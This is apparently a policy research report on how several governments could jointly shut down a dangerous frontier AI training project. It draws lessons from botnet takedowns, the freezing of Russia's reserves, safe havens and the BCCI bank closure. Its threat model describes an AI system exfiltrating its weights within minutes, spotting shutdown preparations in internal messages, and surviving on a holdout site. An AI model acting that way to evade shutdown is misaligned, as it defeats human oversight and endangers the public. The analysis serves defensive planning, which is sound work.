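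The chance of at least one refusal also grows with the number of governments. If each government has a 90 percent chance of joining, independently of the others, the chance that all four join is about 66 percent (0.9⁴). With ten governments, it falls to about 35 percent.

Real decisions would not be independent, because the governments would see much of the same evidence, talk to one another and worry about acting alone. This makes them more likely to agree, which raises the chance that all four join. If they always made the same choice, all four would join in 90 percent of cases. If instead the evidence is convincing 90 percent of the time, and each government joins 98 percent of the time when it is convincing and 18 percent when it is not, each still joins 90 percent of the time overall, but all four join in 83 percent of cases.

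The chance that all four refuse also rises, from 0.01 percent to about 4.5 percent. Shared evidence therefore makes a partial shutdown less likely and complete failure more likely. Free riding would have the opposite effect. If each government hoped that the others would bear the burden, and no two ever refused at the same time, all four would join in only 60 percent of cases.

Delays are probably correlated too. If all four governments acted at the same moment, the average wait would fall from 4.2 days to two. But if each started deliberating only after the previous one had acted, the average would rise to eight days.

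The governments would also have to decide whether to wait for one another. If each stops its sites as soon as it can, the project runs for the equivalent of two more days at full power on average, compared with 4.2 days if they all wait until the last is ready. Waiting keeps the plan secret for longer, which helps if the developer or the system might exploit a warning. But it mostly just delays the shutdown if the developer is cooperative and the system can't copy itself.

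### Moving the weights

Sending a 2-terabyte file over a 10-gigabit link takes about 27 minutes. In the example above, an average of 3.7 days pass between the first government's action and the last, which is long enough to send almost 200 copies. Cabinets could not realistically decide fast enough to close that gap, so governments would have to cut or slow the sites' outside links before the developer or the system learned of the shutdown. If the links were slowed to a thousandth of their speed, the same transfer would take over 18 days.

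A small data center in a fifth country could then run some copies of the model, though it couldn't continue a large training run. Barnett and colleagues list building models that run only on particular hardware as one way to make stolen weights harder to use, but they rate its readiness as low. For now, someone with a secret copy could restart the project months later, even after every original site had stopped.

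A holdout that serves customers from its site wouldn't need to move anything, because the weights are already there. This weakens the comparison between a holdout and a rival country. In Gan's scenario, a rival six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped, or 4.4 months with equal compute. But the Emirati site would start level with the leader.

### Safe havens in other fields

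Criminals, shipowners and companies have long used countries that don't enforce other countries' rules. The closest parallel to an AI data center is bulletproof hosting, in which a company knowingly rents servers to criminals. These companies increasingly resell machines they have leased or stolen from legitimate providers, according to *Bulletproof Defense* (2025), from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre.

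On May 20, 2025, the European Union sanctioned one such company, Stark Industries, for helping Russian state hackers. *One Step Ahead* (2025), by the security company Recorded Future, reconstructs how Stark prepared. By April 10, Stark had begun to move its Russian operations to a Moscow provider. The press published the leaked sanctions plan on May 8, and on May 13 the parent company registered a new entity to take over Stark's network. By May 29, the business had a new name and a new owner, the Dutch company WorkTitans. Recorded Future found that the sanctions caused no lasting disruption. The EU mentioned the parent company several times in its listing but didn't sanction it.

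In one case, the servers were easier to stop than the company, and a single raid by the country hosting them achieved more than a year of sanctions had. On May 18, 2026, Dutch investigators arrested two men, searched two data centers and seized more than 800 servers, according to Krebs on Security (2026). The Dutch authorities didn't name the companies involved, but journalists identified them, according to The Record. WorkTitans had reached the wider internet through a single provider.

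The people behind a project can be harder to reach than its servers. Russia's constitution forbids extraditing Russian citizens. In December 2019, the United States charged Maksim Yakubets, the alleged leader of the hacking group Evil Corp, and offered $5 million for information leading to his arrest. He was still free almost five years later. Suspects like him are safe mainly in their home country, since other countries can arrest them when they travel.

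A shipowner can choose a flag of convenience by registering a ship in a country with light rules and low taxes. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register more than 40 percent of the world's shipping capacity. To get around lax registries, 14 European countries agreed in 1982 to inspect foreign ships in their ports, where officials can detain an unsafe vessel whatever its flag. They didn't need Liberia's consent because the ships had to use European ports.

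This works less well against tankers that carry sanctioned Russian, Iranian and Venezuelan oil, because they can avoid European ports. Estimates of this fleet in 2025 ranged from about 600 ships to well over 1,000. The EU had listed 557 by that October, yet Russia was still exporting roughly as much crude oil by sea as before its invasion of Ukraine. India and China bought most of it, often at a discount. American sanctions could reach further. In January 2025, a Chinese port group in Shandong banned tankers on the American list, although China's government rejected the sanctions. Traders could still use other ports and unlisted ships.

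Tax havens lost much of their advantage once other countries could act without them. From 2014, foreign banks that didn't report their American customers faced a 30 percent tax on certain payments from the United States. Over 100 jurisdictions later agreed to exchange account data automatically. The EU Tax Observatory, a research group in Paris, estimated in 2023 that about a quarter of households' offshore wealth still escaped tax, down from nearly all of it in the 2000s.

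Companies moved about $1 trillion of profit to tax havens in 2022, more than a third of what they earned outside their home countries. Under the global minimum tax, which began in 2024, large companies should pay at least 15 percent in each country where they operate. If a haven charges less, another country can collect the difference, so the haven loses revenue by keeping its rate low. Bermuda introduced its first corporate income tax, of 15 percent for large multinationals, in 2025, and the United Arab Emirates adopted a similar minimum. The OECD, which ran the negotiations, forecast that the share of multinational profits taxed below 15 percent would fall from 36 percent to about 7 percent.

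A powerful country can still get an exception. In June 2025, after the United States threatened retaliatory taxes, the other G7 countries agreed to exempt American companies from the main parts of the minimum tax.

| Haven | What weakened it | What kept it going |
|---|---|---|
| Bulletproof hosting | Raids where the servers stand | Leaks, new company names and servers in Russia |
| Refusal to extradite | Arrests abroad | Protection by a powerful state |
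| Flags of convenience | Inspections in other countries' ports | Low costs for shipowners |
| Sanctioned oil | Fear of American sanctions | Large buyers outside the sanctions |
| Tax havens | Taxes and reporting rules that other countries can enforce | Exemptions and remaining loopholes |

Pressure worked best where outsiders controlled something the haven's customers needed, such as a port or access to American banks, and worst where a large country wanted the service to continue.

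### Would an AI safe haven last?

A haven for frontier training would be harder to hide and to supply than most of these. At full size, the planned Abu Dhabi campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). Even a 200 MW site would use about 1 percent of that demand. A haven would also need foreign chips and spare parts. Meta's 2024 training of a Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, mostly because of hardware problems. Without spares, a site would gradually lose capacity, though it could probably run for months or years.

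A large site can take a year or less to build. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites 12 months as the fastest planned time for a gigawatt data center and about four months as the fastest so far for any frontier facility. Both are well below the 22 months estimated earlier for an average Emirati project. A country that already had the chips and a power supply could therefore offer a project a new site within a year, but not during an emergency that lasted days.

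Sites may also become less visible. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Emirates are replacing the single Abu Dhabi campus with smaller, hardened sites. Outsiders would then have more places to watch. Better algorithms would make the problem worse. If the computation needed fell by two-thirds each year, work that requires 200 MW today would require about 7 MW after three years.

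Running a finished model is much more like bulletproof hosting. A few rented racks in an ordinary data center would run some copies without attracting attention. Governments that found the first haven might only push the model into another.

### Pressure on a holdout

The quickest way to put pressure on the site would be to cut its network connections. Telecoms companies in other countries could refuse its traffic within hours, but nearly all of them would have to do so. In March 2022, two large American carriers, Cogent and Lumen, cut ties with Russian networks, and Russia stayed online through other carriers. WorkTitans would have been easier to isolate because it had only one provider.

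Other measures are slower. Suppliers could recall their technicians within days, but a shortage of parts would take months to have much effect. Scher and colleagues propose export controls, sanctions and visa bans against countries outside a global halt and, as a last resort, disrupting their AI projects. An attack on a data center in a friendly country could start a wider conflict, and it wouldn't recover weights that had already been moved elsewhere.

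Acting states could also ask a reluctant host to take a smaller step than a full shutdown. The Emirati government might agree to disconnect its site from the internet within an hour while it considered a full shutdown. This would limit what the system could do outside the building and be easier to reverse than a shutdown.

### Does one refusal defeat the shutdown?

Scher and colleagues write that a worldwide halt "must extend to all countries" because the remaining developers would otherwise continue toward superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at all mental tasks. But they estimate that an American pause might gain six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a joint American and Chinese pause would probably gain a couple of years before someone else did. A halt that left out some countries would eventually fail, but it could provide time to bring in those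 that had refused.

For a single project, the benefit of shutting down without one host depends on whether the danger grows with the number of machines or exists as long as any copy is running. Suppose each 100 MW of running machines carries a 1 percent chance per day that the system escapes. Over three days, the full project would have a 45 percent chance of escaping, while the Emirati site alone would have about 6 percent. The other governments would therefore greatly reduce the risk by shutting down their own sites, even without the Emirates. If one connected copy were certain to cause the same disaster, shutting down the other sites would achieve almost nothing unless the governments could isolate the Emirati one.

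If one host refuses, the survival of a copy of the AI is not enough to show that the whole shutdown is pointless. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a prediction of extinction must explain why later intervention and recovery would fail too. Similarly, anyone who claims that a refusal makes the shutdown pointless must explain why network isolation, defenses at the likely targets and further pressure would all fail.

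It also matters which government refuses. If Norway alone kept its 100 MW running, the three-month training run would take five years at equal efficiency. If the United States alone refused, it could finish the run in less than four months with its 1,600 MW.

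## How fast have governments acted together before?

In February 2022, Western governments took about three days to agree to freeze the reserves of Russia's central bank, and about a day and a half more to put the freeze into effect. That is the fastest large case with a detailed public record. Police from several countries can take down hundreds of servers used by criminals within a few days, but only after months or years of preparation.

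The table separates the time governments needed to prepare and decide from the time between their first and last actions. Emotet, LockBit and the targets of Operation Endgame were services that criminals used to break into other people's computers. Sberbank is Russia's largest bank.

| Case | States acting | Preparation and decision | Execution | Known warning to the target | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
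| Emotet, January 2021 | 8 or 9 | 29 months | 1 day for the takeover | None | Active again after almost 10 months |
| LockBit, February 2024 | 10 or 11 | At least 22 months | 1 to 2 days | None | New website within a week, but fewer attacks |
| Endgame, May 2024 | 7 | About 2 years | 3 days | None | Successors active within a year |
| Endgame, May 2025 | 7 | 12 months after the previous phase | 4 days | None | One target, DanaBot, back within 6 months |
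| Endgame, November 2025 | Up to 10 | 6 months after the previous phase | 4 days | An arrest a week earlier | Unclear |
| Endgame, June 2026 | 8 | 7 months after the previous phase | 5 days | None | One target, StealC, had 102 servers 5 months later |
| Endgame, November 2026 | 9 | 5 months after the previous phase | Within a week | None | Too early to tell |
| Russian reserves, February 2022 | 31, including the 27 EU members | 3 days, after 3 months of general planning | About 1.5 days | Signs that Moscow was moving money | Currency recovered within weeks; reserves stayed frozen |
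| Full asset freeze on Sberbank, 2022 | 29, including the 27 EU members | 41 days from the invasion to the first freeze | 106 days | Milder sanctions from the first day | Bank kept operating in Russia |

### How police synchronize a takedown

National police seize servers, with orders from their own courts. Europol, the EU's police agency, and Eurojust, its agency for cooperation between prosecutors, can't seize servers themselves, but they help national police work from the same evidence and act at the same time.

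The best documented example is the international operation against Emotet, malicious software that spread through email attachments. Its operators sold other criminals access to the infected computers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* puts their number at about 1.6 million computers.

The police first had to find the servers that controlled those computers. According to *Gefangen im Netz* by the Frankfurt prosecutor Bertram (2022), the German investigation began with a tip about a server in Brazil whose activity logs anyone could read. The logs led to a server in Germany. Police monitored it and reached a dead end, but they found better leads by analyzing the software itself and went on to monitor many more servers. BornCity's *German BKA initiate a takedown of Emotet malware infrastructure* (2021) dates the start of the German investigation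 to August 2018. ITPro's *Europol takes down 'dangerous' Emotet botnet* reported that Britain's National Crime Agency and its partners spent nearly two years mapping the network.

Meanwhile the investigators had to agree on a common plan, because a country that seized its servers early would have warned the operators to move the rest. Eurojust organized regular meetings for this. For LockBit, Eurojust (2024) lists five coordination meetings and 27 operational meetings over 22 months, about one every three weeks, plus four week-long technical sessions.

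Each country then needed its own legal orders. The Frankfurt prosecutors wrote their requests to the Netherlands, Ukraine and Lithuania together with colleagues there, so that each country could legally do what they asked. Dutch police relied on a new law that allowed them to hack into servers. Emotet's addresses changed constantly, so an order that named particular machines would soon have been out of date. The Germans therefore used a "hybrid" order that combined seizure with technical measures and extended to systems they discovered later.

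Under the EU's rules for gathering evidence across borders, the country that receives a request normally has 30 days to decide whether to accept it and another 90 to carry it out. For urgent measures to preserve evidence, it should decide within 24 hours where practicable.

On January 26, 2021, police took over Emotet's network from the inside. Staff at Europol and Eurojust kept the national teams in contact, partly by video because of the pandemic. Police in Ukraine searched the premises of a suspect and two witnesses the same day. The public announcement followed on January 27, when it could no longer warn anyone. According to ASIS International's *Global Law Enforcement Effort Takes Down EMOTET*, one participant said they had found and taken all of the operators' backups.

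Reaching the infected computers took much longer. Each one tried to contact Emotet's servers about every 15 minutes, so the police put a file there that would cut the computers off from Emotet's operators once downloaded. An FBI affidavit in *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (Newman, 2021) shows that only about 2,000 of more than 45,000 infected computers in the United States had received the file by February 19. The FBI had already used three warrants and was asking for a fourth, which would last 14 days. It wasn't certain that it needed the warrants, since foreign police had placed the file on a server abroad.

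Agence Europe reports that some of these investigations involve petabytes of data and that many police departments struggle to recruit and train qualified staff. Both problems add to the delay. The police also had no deadline and could wait until every country was ready, so the preparation times in the table don't show how fast they could have acted in an emergency.

### How soon the criminals came back

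LockBit rented out ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In February 2024, police took down 34 of its servers in eight countries and arrested two people in Poland and Ukraine. News of the operation emerged on February 19 and the details on February 20, according to SiliconANGLE's *LockBit ransomware gang returns after being temporarily disrupted by law enforcement* (2024). SiliconANGLE counted 11 countries involved in the operation, while Eurojust counted ten.

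Insurance Journal (2024) reported that LockBit claimed to have restored its servers that Saturday, five days after the first news. The group blamed a flaw in PHP, a common web programming language, and said that its backup servers without PHP had survived (Computing's *LockBit re-emerges a week after takedown*). But in May 2024, the National Crime Agency said that LockBit's monthly attacks in Britain had fallen by 73 percent since the operation.

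Emotet stayed inactive for longer. *Emotet Returns* (Duncan, 2021) recorded new activity on November 15, 2021, 293 days after the takeover. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* called the comeback surprising because police had used their access to disable the software on infected computers on April 25.

Operation Endgame grew out of the Emotet case and involved some of the same suspects. Eurojust's *Major operation to take down dangerous malware systems* (2024) explains that Emotet's operators had built new networks after losing the old one. Eurojust's *Coordinated action to take down the most dangerous malware variants* (2025) describes a second phase against the successors of the first phase's targets. DanaBot, one of the programs hit in that phase, had resurfaced by November 2025, according to TechRadar's *Operation Endgame 3.0 push takes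 down more cybercrime servers, disrupting criminal gangs*.

StealC, a program that steals passwords, shows the same pattern. It was one of three targets in June 2026, when police and companies took 326 servers offline. In November they took down another 102, all used for StealC, according to Help Net Security's *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins* (2026).

The coalition has become quicker with practice. The first phase took about two years to prepare, and later phases followed at intervals of five to twelve months. Each later phase may have taken longer than that to prepare, because the police can work on several at once. Eurojust's *Authorities continue to protect citizens from cybercriminals during major malware operation* (2025) describes how working together since 2022 allowed prosecutors to talk to each other in real time and get help with urgent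 legal requests during the action days.

Even so, the actions were not always simultaneous. Greek police arrested a suspect on November 3, 2025, a week before the action days began (Lakshmanan, 2025). In June 2026, the police announced one takedown on June 18, during the action week, and the other two on June 24 (Help Net Security, *Law enforcement hits StealC and Amadey malware networks*, 2026). Such gaps did little visible harm when the targets were separate criminal groups, but they could matter much more if every site belonged to one project.

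### Freezing Russia's reserves over a weekend

A central bank holds reserves of foreign currency and gold so that it can support its own currency and pay for imports in a crisis. Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, its central bank had about $643 billion, much of it in Western countries. Financial Times' *The New Era of Financial Warfare* (2022) reconstructs how those countries decided to block the money:

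- **November 2021:** Western intelligence detects the Russian buildup. The United States begins planning sanctions with the EU, Britain and others.
- **Thursday, February 24:** Russia invades. Within hours, Canada's finance minister, Chrystia Freeland, sends Washington a written plan to target the central bank. Canada's prime minister raises it at an emergency G7 meeting, and Italy's prime minister, Mario Draghi, argues for it at an EU summit that night.
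- **Saturday, February 26:** The president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, spends the day on the phone. The US Treasury secretary, Janet Yellen, is still studying the details, so von der Leyen asks Draghi to call her. They reach agreement by the evening, and the governments announce the measure that night.
- **Sunday, February 27:** British officials work through the weekend on the details. Japan also joins over the weekend, according to Jacobin's *How Europe Learned to Use Central Banks as a Weapon* (2022).
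- **Monday, February 28:** The British have to be ready when London's markets open at 7 a.m. The American and EU legal acts carry this date.

The ruble lost a quarter of its value within hours that Monday. Fortune (2022) reported that Russia's central bank more than doubled a key interest rate and made exporters convert their foreign earnings into rubles. Five weeks later the ruble had recovered much of the loss, but Russia still could not use the frozen reserves.

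The governments did not have a finished plan for this measure. According to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, it was so extreme that neither the Americans nor the Europeans had examined it thoroughly. Before the war, they had mostly planned which Russian banks to exclude from Swift, the system banks use to send each other payment messages. But they did have a working group of officials who knew one another. Senior American officials had spent 10 to 15 hours a week on secure calls with the EU and its members. If the calls began in mid-November, they totaled 140 to 210 hours before the invasion.

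Few people had to agree. On the EU side, von der Leyen's chief of staff ran the effort from her office, and an EU diplomat said that nobody else had the full picture. European officials had assured the White House that they would follow if it was ready to act. By Saturday the main doubt was Yellen's fear that other countries would stop trusting the dollar with their reserves.

Russia had some warning. An EU official told the Financial Times about reports that Moscow had started placing orders, and the public announcement came about a day and a half before European markets opened. But Moscow could do little with the time, because most markets were closed until Monday and the countries that issue the main convertible currencies were all taking part. It had protected part of its reserves earlier by holding them in gold at home and in Chinese currency. *West to sanction Russia's central bank*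 (Aris, 2022) puts the frozen share at 40 to 60 percent. Other estimates go up to about two thirds.

### Unanimity and the slower sanctions lists

The EU's 27 member governments must normally agree unanimously to impose sanctions, though a government may abstain without blocking the decision. A further regulation, which binds banks and companies, needs only a qualified majority. Most sanctions on Russia expire after six or twelve months unless all the governments renew them, so a country that agreed once can still veto their renewal.

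Unanimity costs little time when nobody objects, as in February 2022. When one government does object, it can delay everyone else or win an exemption:

- In 2020, Cyprus held up sanctions on officials in Belarus for weeks because it wanted the EU to act against Turkey too. Britain and Canada went ahead on September 29, and the EU followed on October 2.
- On May 4, 2022, the Commission proposed an embargo on Russian oil. The EU adopted it on June 3, after Hungary had obtained an exemption for oil that arrives by pipeline.

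In December 2025, the EU avoided a veto over the frozen Russian reserves by using an economic emergency clause that requires only a qualified majority. The reserves now stay frozen without a vote every six months. Hungary and Slovakia opposed the move.

Governments took much longer to align their sanctions lists of people and banks than to agree on the reserve freeze. Britain and the United States froze the assets of VTB, Russia's second-largest bank, on the day of the invasion, and the EU did so 43 days later. Both countries froze Sberbank's assets on April 6, 2022, and the EU followed on July 21. Britain listed Gazprombank, which handled payments for Russian gas, in March 2022, but the United States didn't list it until November 2024. Britain listed the businessman Roman Abramovich on March 10, 2022, and the EU did so five days later, but the United States still hadn't listed him two years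 after that.

Some of these gaps existed because European countries were still paying for Russian energy. Others arose because each government needs enough evidence to justify each name under its own law. In April 2024, an EU court annulled the 2022 listings of the bankers Petr Aven and Mikhail Fridman because the evidence was too weak. Lists can differ even when governments announce sanctions together. In a later action connected with LockBit, Britain sanctioned 15 Russians linked to the hacking group Evil Corp, while the United States sanctioned six and Australia two, according to teiss.

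In March 2022, Britain passed a law that let ministers copy a sanctions listing by the United States, the EU, Canada or Australia for 56 days while they prepared their own case. They added more than 370 names on the day it took effect. A similar rule could let a host government stop an AI data center for a few days based on another government's finding, while its own experts checked the evidence.

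France and Finland would each shut down data centers under their own law, so the EU's unanimity rule would not itself delay them. The rule would matter if governments wanted EU sanctions against a developer that had moved its project or a country that sheltered it.

### How well the comparison fits an AI project

The physical work should be easier than in the Emotet case. Emotet ran on several hundred servers, most of which the police had to discover, while the hypothetical project has a small number of very large sites in four countries. With records from the developer and the cloud companies, officials could map these sites in hours, whereas mapping Emotet took the police two years. They would save less time on the legal orders, because several of the governments have no tested power to issue them. They might save no time on agreeing about the danger, because the evidence about an AI system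 might consist of logs that only the developer's engineers understand, whereas everyone could see that Russia had invaded Ukraine.

Secrecy would also work differently. Emotet's operators didn't know the police were watching their servers, and they could hardly go to court to defend their business. BCCI, the licensed bank that regulators closed in 1991, is a closer match than any criminal network because an AI developer is a lawful company that can challenge a shutdown in court. The developer may also be the one that reports the danger. If it wants to help, governments gain nothing by hiding the shutdown from it, and they need its records.

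The AI system might notice the preparations, for instance by reading its developer's internal messages, and it has more chances to do so the longer officials spend exchanging drafts. The hosting company Stark Industries spent more than a month preparing for EU sanctions, but an AI system could send a copy of its weights abroad in under half an hour.

The Russian case suggests how to deal with this. The governments could announce the freeze before their legal texts were ready because most of Russia's options were already closed off for the weekend. In an AI emergency, cutting the data centers' outside network links could limit the system's options in a similar way. Governments would have to cut all the links at about the same time, but they could then take a day or two to settle the rest of the shutdown without much risk that a copy would escape. The system could still do harm inside the buildings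 or keep improving itself there.

The criminals' recoveries are a warning mainly about copies of a finished model, because someone with stolen weights could start again on rented servers, while a large training project would be much harder to rebuild. If the AI system had already spread to machines that nobody had listed, the closest precedent would be Sality, a network of infected computers that passed instructions to one another without a central server. Europol had worked on the case since 2017 by the time American-led police cut the network off from its operator on August 31, 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026).

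The reserve freeze is therefore the best guide to how fast governments could decide, though it is probably optimistic because the officials were already in daily contact and angry at the same enemy. It took a little over four days, from the invasion to the opening of London's markets. The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX took three and a half days without a joint plan. If the American, Emirati, Norwegian and British governments had clear legal powers, a list of sites and officials who had practiced together, they might decide in one to three days and carry out the shutdown within another day. That would be fast enough for a training run with weeks still to go, but too slow for a system already attacking other computers, unless someone could isolate it first.

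## What did the 1991 closure of the bank BCCI show?

On July 5, 1991, regulators in eight countries closed the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) without warning the Gulf government that owned most of it. They acted 11 days after receiving an auditors' report of massive fraud. The closure showed that several governments can stop a lawful company on the same day, against its owner's wishes. But the auditors had first reported fraud more than 14 months earlier, Hong Kong acted later, and the fight over the bank's money lasted for years.

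The Pakistani banker Agha Hasan Abedi founded BCCI in 1972 with the support of Abu Dhabi's ruler, Sheikh Zayed. By 1991 it had about $20 billion in assets, at least a million depositors and offices in nearly 70 countries. Its managers had hidden billions of dollars in losses and secretly bought American banks.

Three official accounts cover different parts of the BCCI case. Lord Justice Bingham, a British judge, examined how the British authorities had supervised the bank. In *The BCCI Affair* (1992), Kerry and Brown reported to the US Senate on the bank's crimes and on the officials who missed them. The Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, studied the closure and its aftermath in *The Insolvency Liquidation of a Multinational Bank* (BIS, 1992).

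### A bank that nobody supervised as a whole

BCCI's holding company was in Luxembourg and owned two main banks. BCCI S.A., also registered in Luxembourg, had 47 branches, and BCCI Overseas, registered in the Cayman Islands, had 63. Other subsidiaries and affiliates had another 255 offices. Abedi ran the group from London for most of its history. Until the late 1980s the two banks had different auditors, and neither could examine the whole group.

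Supervision was divided in the same way. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Regulators* explains that Luxembourg was responsible for supervising a group that did 98 percent of its business elsewhere. The Cayman Islands hardly regulated banks at all. The Bank of England, Britain's central bank and bank supervisor, regarded BCCI as a foreign bank and let Luxembourg take the lead.

In 1985, Luxembourg's regulators suggested that BCCI put its British business into a separate British company, which would have made the Bank of England the lead supervisor. The Bank of England discouraged the idea. That December its examiners spent a week at BCCI's London offices, and one wrote that he was "absolutely certain" the real head office was there.

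Luxembourg then pressed for a "college" in which supervisors from several countries would share the work. They formed it in 1987 and first met in April 1988. At that meeting they discussed BCCI's huge loans to a few borrowers but set no timetable for reducing them. They also considered inviting more countries, perhaps including the United States. BCCI's chief executive, Swaleh Naqvi, objected that a larger group would be unmanageable. He also had reason to keep the Americans out, because some of the loans would have revealed BCCI's secret stake in First American, a large Washington bank.

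### Fifteen months between the fraud report and the closure

The Bank of England had distrusted BCCI since the 1970s. In 1978 it stopped BCCI from opening more British branches, and in 1980 it refused BCCI full banking status. In October 1988, American prosecutors charged two BCCI subsidiaries with laundering drug money. The subsidiaries pleaded guilty in January 1990.

On April 18, 1990, the auditor Price Waterhouse told the Bank of England that some of BCCI's transactions were "false and deceitful". The Bank of England supported a rescue instead of closing BCCI. Abu Dhabi raised its stake to 77 percent, provided $1.2 billion and guaranteed the losses. The parties to the rescue told neither the depositors nor the US Federal Reserve how bad BCCI's condition was. The Bank of England also let BCCI move its headquarters, senior staff and records to Abu Dhabi, beyond the reach of British investigators.

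Officials had a reason to wait, since closing a bank is certain to cause its depositors losses, while a rescue might protect them. The Bank of England's governor later testified that the evidence in 1990 had shown individual frauds but not a fraudulent system. According to the government's summary of Bingham's report in Hansard (1992), the record of parliamentary debates, the Bank of England should have pursued its leads more vigorously but did not act in bad faith or take part in a cover-up. The Senate report went further and described the Bank of England as an inadvertent partner in a cover-up.

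In March 1991, the Bank of England commissioned a formal investigation of BCCI by Price Waterhouse under section 41 of Britain's Banking Act. The draft report arrived on June 24 according to the Basel Committee, or June 22 according to the Senate. It described large-scale fraud by many people inside and outside BCCI. The Bank of England consulted some of BCCI's other supervisors, and they agreed to take control of BCCI S.A. and BCCI Overseas together.

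The report may not have been the only reason for the closure. Manhattan District Attorney Robert Morgenthau was preparing to indict BCCI, which would have made depositors everywhere rush to withdraw their money. The Senate report lists both the report and the expected indictment as causes. The Bank of England insisted that only the new evidence mattered, but several leading participants told Bingham that they couldn't explain the sudden closure without the American cases, according to The Independent's *Bank shares blame for BCCI delay*. Morgenthau's indictment came on July 29.

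### How many countries acted on July 5?

The best count of the countries where BCCI's assets were seized is eight. American Banker's *BCCI Assets Are Seized In 8 Nations; Fraud Cited* lists nine places, but one of them, the Cayman Islands, is a British territory. Some later summaries give seven, which doesn't match this list.

| Place | Action on July 5 |
|---|---|
| Luxembourg | The supervisor asked a court to suspend BCCI S.A.'s payments and put the bank under controlled management |
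| United Kingdom | The Bank of England asked a court to wind up BCCI S.A., and the court appointed provisional liquidators |
| Cayman Islands | The governor appointed a receiver to take over BCCI Overseas and two related companies |
| United States | State regulators took over the New York and Los Angeles offices |
| Argentina, Canada, France, Spain and Switzerland | Regulators closed BCCI's offices |

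Luxembourg's chief regulator, Pierre Jaans, said that central banks in all 69 countries where BCCI operated had acted, except those in the Middle East, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators Around World Seize BCCI; Fraud Is Alleged*. This was at least premature, since Hong Kong had not yet closed its BCCI bank. Luxembourg had told every supervisor of a BCCI S.A. branch about the closure and asked them to act consistently, so Jaans may have counted countries that had only received the request.

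The eight countries could cripple the bank without reaching every office at once, because $10.6 billion of its assets, just over half the total, were in Luxembourg and Britain.

### Why Abu Dhabi wasn't told

Abu Dhabi was still trying to save BCCI when the regulators closed it. It had provided more cash in May 1991 and was negotiating to split the group into three banks, based in London, Abu Dhabi and Hong Kong. Its representatives were in Luxembourg on July 5, when Jaans met shareholders and managers there.

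The Basel study's general reason for secrecy is that people connected with a failing bank could use early information to gain an unfair advantage over other creditors. This risk was unusually severe at BCCI. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Abu Dhabi* describes the emirate as the bank's main owner, largest depositor and largest borrower. BCCI's senior managers were also based there. A warning to the owner might have reached those managers or led to withdrawals that left less for other creditors.

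Bingham accepted the decision to give the owners no effective advance notice, although he found all the options unattractive. Extracts from his report in The Independent describe the "deep anger and resentment" the decision caused. The Abu Dhabi shareholders had rescued the bank without being obliged to, and they felt accused of bad faith. MEED's later article *Big bills still to be paid* called the Bank of England's dealings with Abu Dhabi "far from coherent", since the Bank of England had encouraged the rescue in 1990.

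Abu Dhabi's anger may have hindered the American investigation. In March 1991, Abu Dhabi had let Federal Reserve investigators see selected BCCI files in their hotel, but that access ended with the closure. Abu Dhabi held at least 18 BCCI officials under house arrest and didn't let American investigators question them. It began showing some documents to American law enforcement only on September 21, 1992, more than 14 months after the closure. Anger may not have been the only reason, because the Senate investigators suspected that Abu Dhabi was hiding its own part in the fraud.

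### What went out of step

Regulators entered the Los Angeles office shortly before 9 a.m., when it was almost 5 p.m. in London and 8 p.m. in Abu Dhabi. The time difference did more harm in the currency markets. A Japanese bank had paid BCCI in yen during the Tokyo business day and was due to receive dollars in New York later on July 5, but BCCI closed before paying them.

Bankers call this Herstatt risk, after a German bank that regulators closed in 1974 when it had received German marks but hadn't yet paid out the dollars it owed in exchange. The BIS study found only a few such losses from BCCI's closure but noted that the amounts "were not minor". It advised supervisors to prepare ways of closing a bank outside business hours.

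Hong Kong's BCCI bank was a separate local company that looked healthy on its own. It met the legal requirements for capital and cash, and a letter dated June 27 promised Abu Dhabi's support. On July 4, the day before BCCI was closed elsewhere, the Hong Kong bank's auditors told the local regulator that it had set aside enough money for bad loans. Hong Kong shut the bank on July 8, three days after the main closure. It did so only after Abu Dhabi refused further support, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Banking & Finance* (1991).

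The legal steps also differed between countries. Luxembourg and Britain still left room for a restructuring, and the British court postponed its decision on winding up BCCI S.A. three times. But US law required American regulators to liquidate a foreign bank's branch once the grounds for doing so existed. Luxembourg ordered the liquidation of BCCI S.A. on January 3, 1992, and the British and Cayman courts issued their own orders on January 14. The postponements in London delayed insurance payments to British depositors, which began only on April 16, according to the Bank of England.

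### The fight over the assets

Luxembourg and Britain treated BCCI S.A. as one company whose creditors everywhere should share its assets. The United States treated a foreign bank's American branches as separate companies and paid their creditors first. It also claimed the bank's other assets in the country. For example, if BCCI's London office had kept $10 million in a New York account, American regulators could have used it to pay customers of the New York office before anyone in London received any of it.

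Criminal law then overrode these rules. BCCI's companies pleaded guilty to American charges in January 1992 and forfeited nearly all their assets in the United States, worth $550 million according to the Los Angeles Times (1992). One part went mainly toward protecting the American deposit insurance fund from losses at banks linked to BCCI, and the rest was for innocent creditors worldwide. But a forfeiture could take assets that creditors expected to share under banking law, and bank supervisors had no role in the criminal case.

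The liquidators in Luxembourg, Britain and the Cayman Islands avoided a longer fight among themselves by agreeing to pool the assets of the two main banks. They estimated that creditors would get back less than 10 cents per dollar without outside money, or 30 to 40 cents if the majority shareholders in Abu Dhabi contributed. The creditors whom regulators were trying to protect therefore depended mainly on Abu Dhabi, which the regulators hadn't warned about the closure in July.

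Courts in all three countries had to approve the arrangement. The British and Cayman courts approved it in June 1992, and Luxembourg's did in October after creditors voted on it, but some creditors appealed. MEED's *BCCI creditors agree to $1,800 million compensation pay-out from Abu Dhabi* reports that a Luxembourg court blocked the first settlement. The creditors' committees accepted a new one, worth $1.8 billion, more than three years after the collapse.

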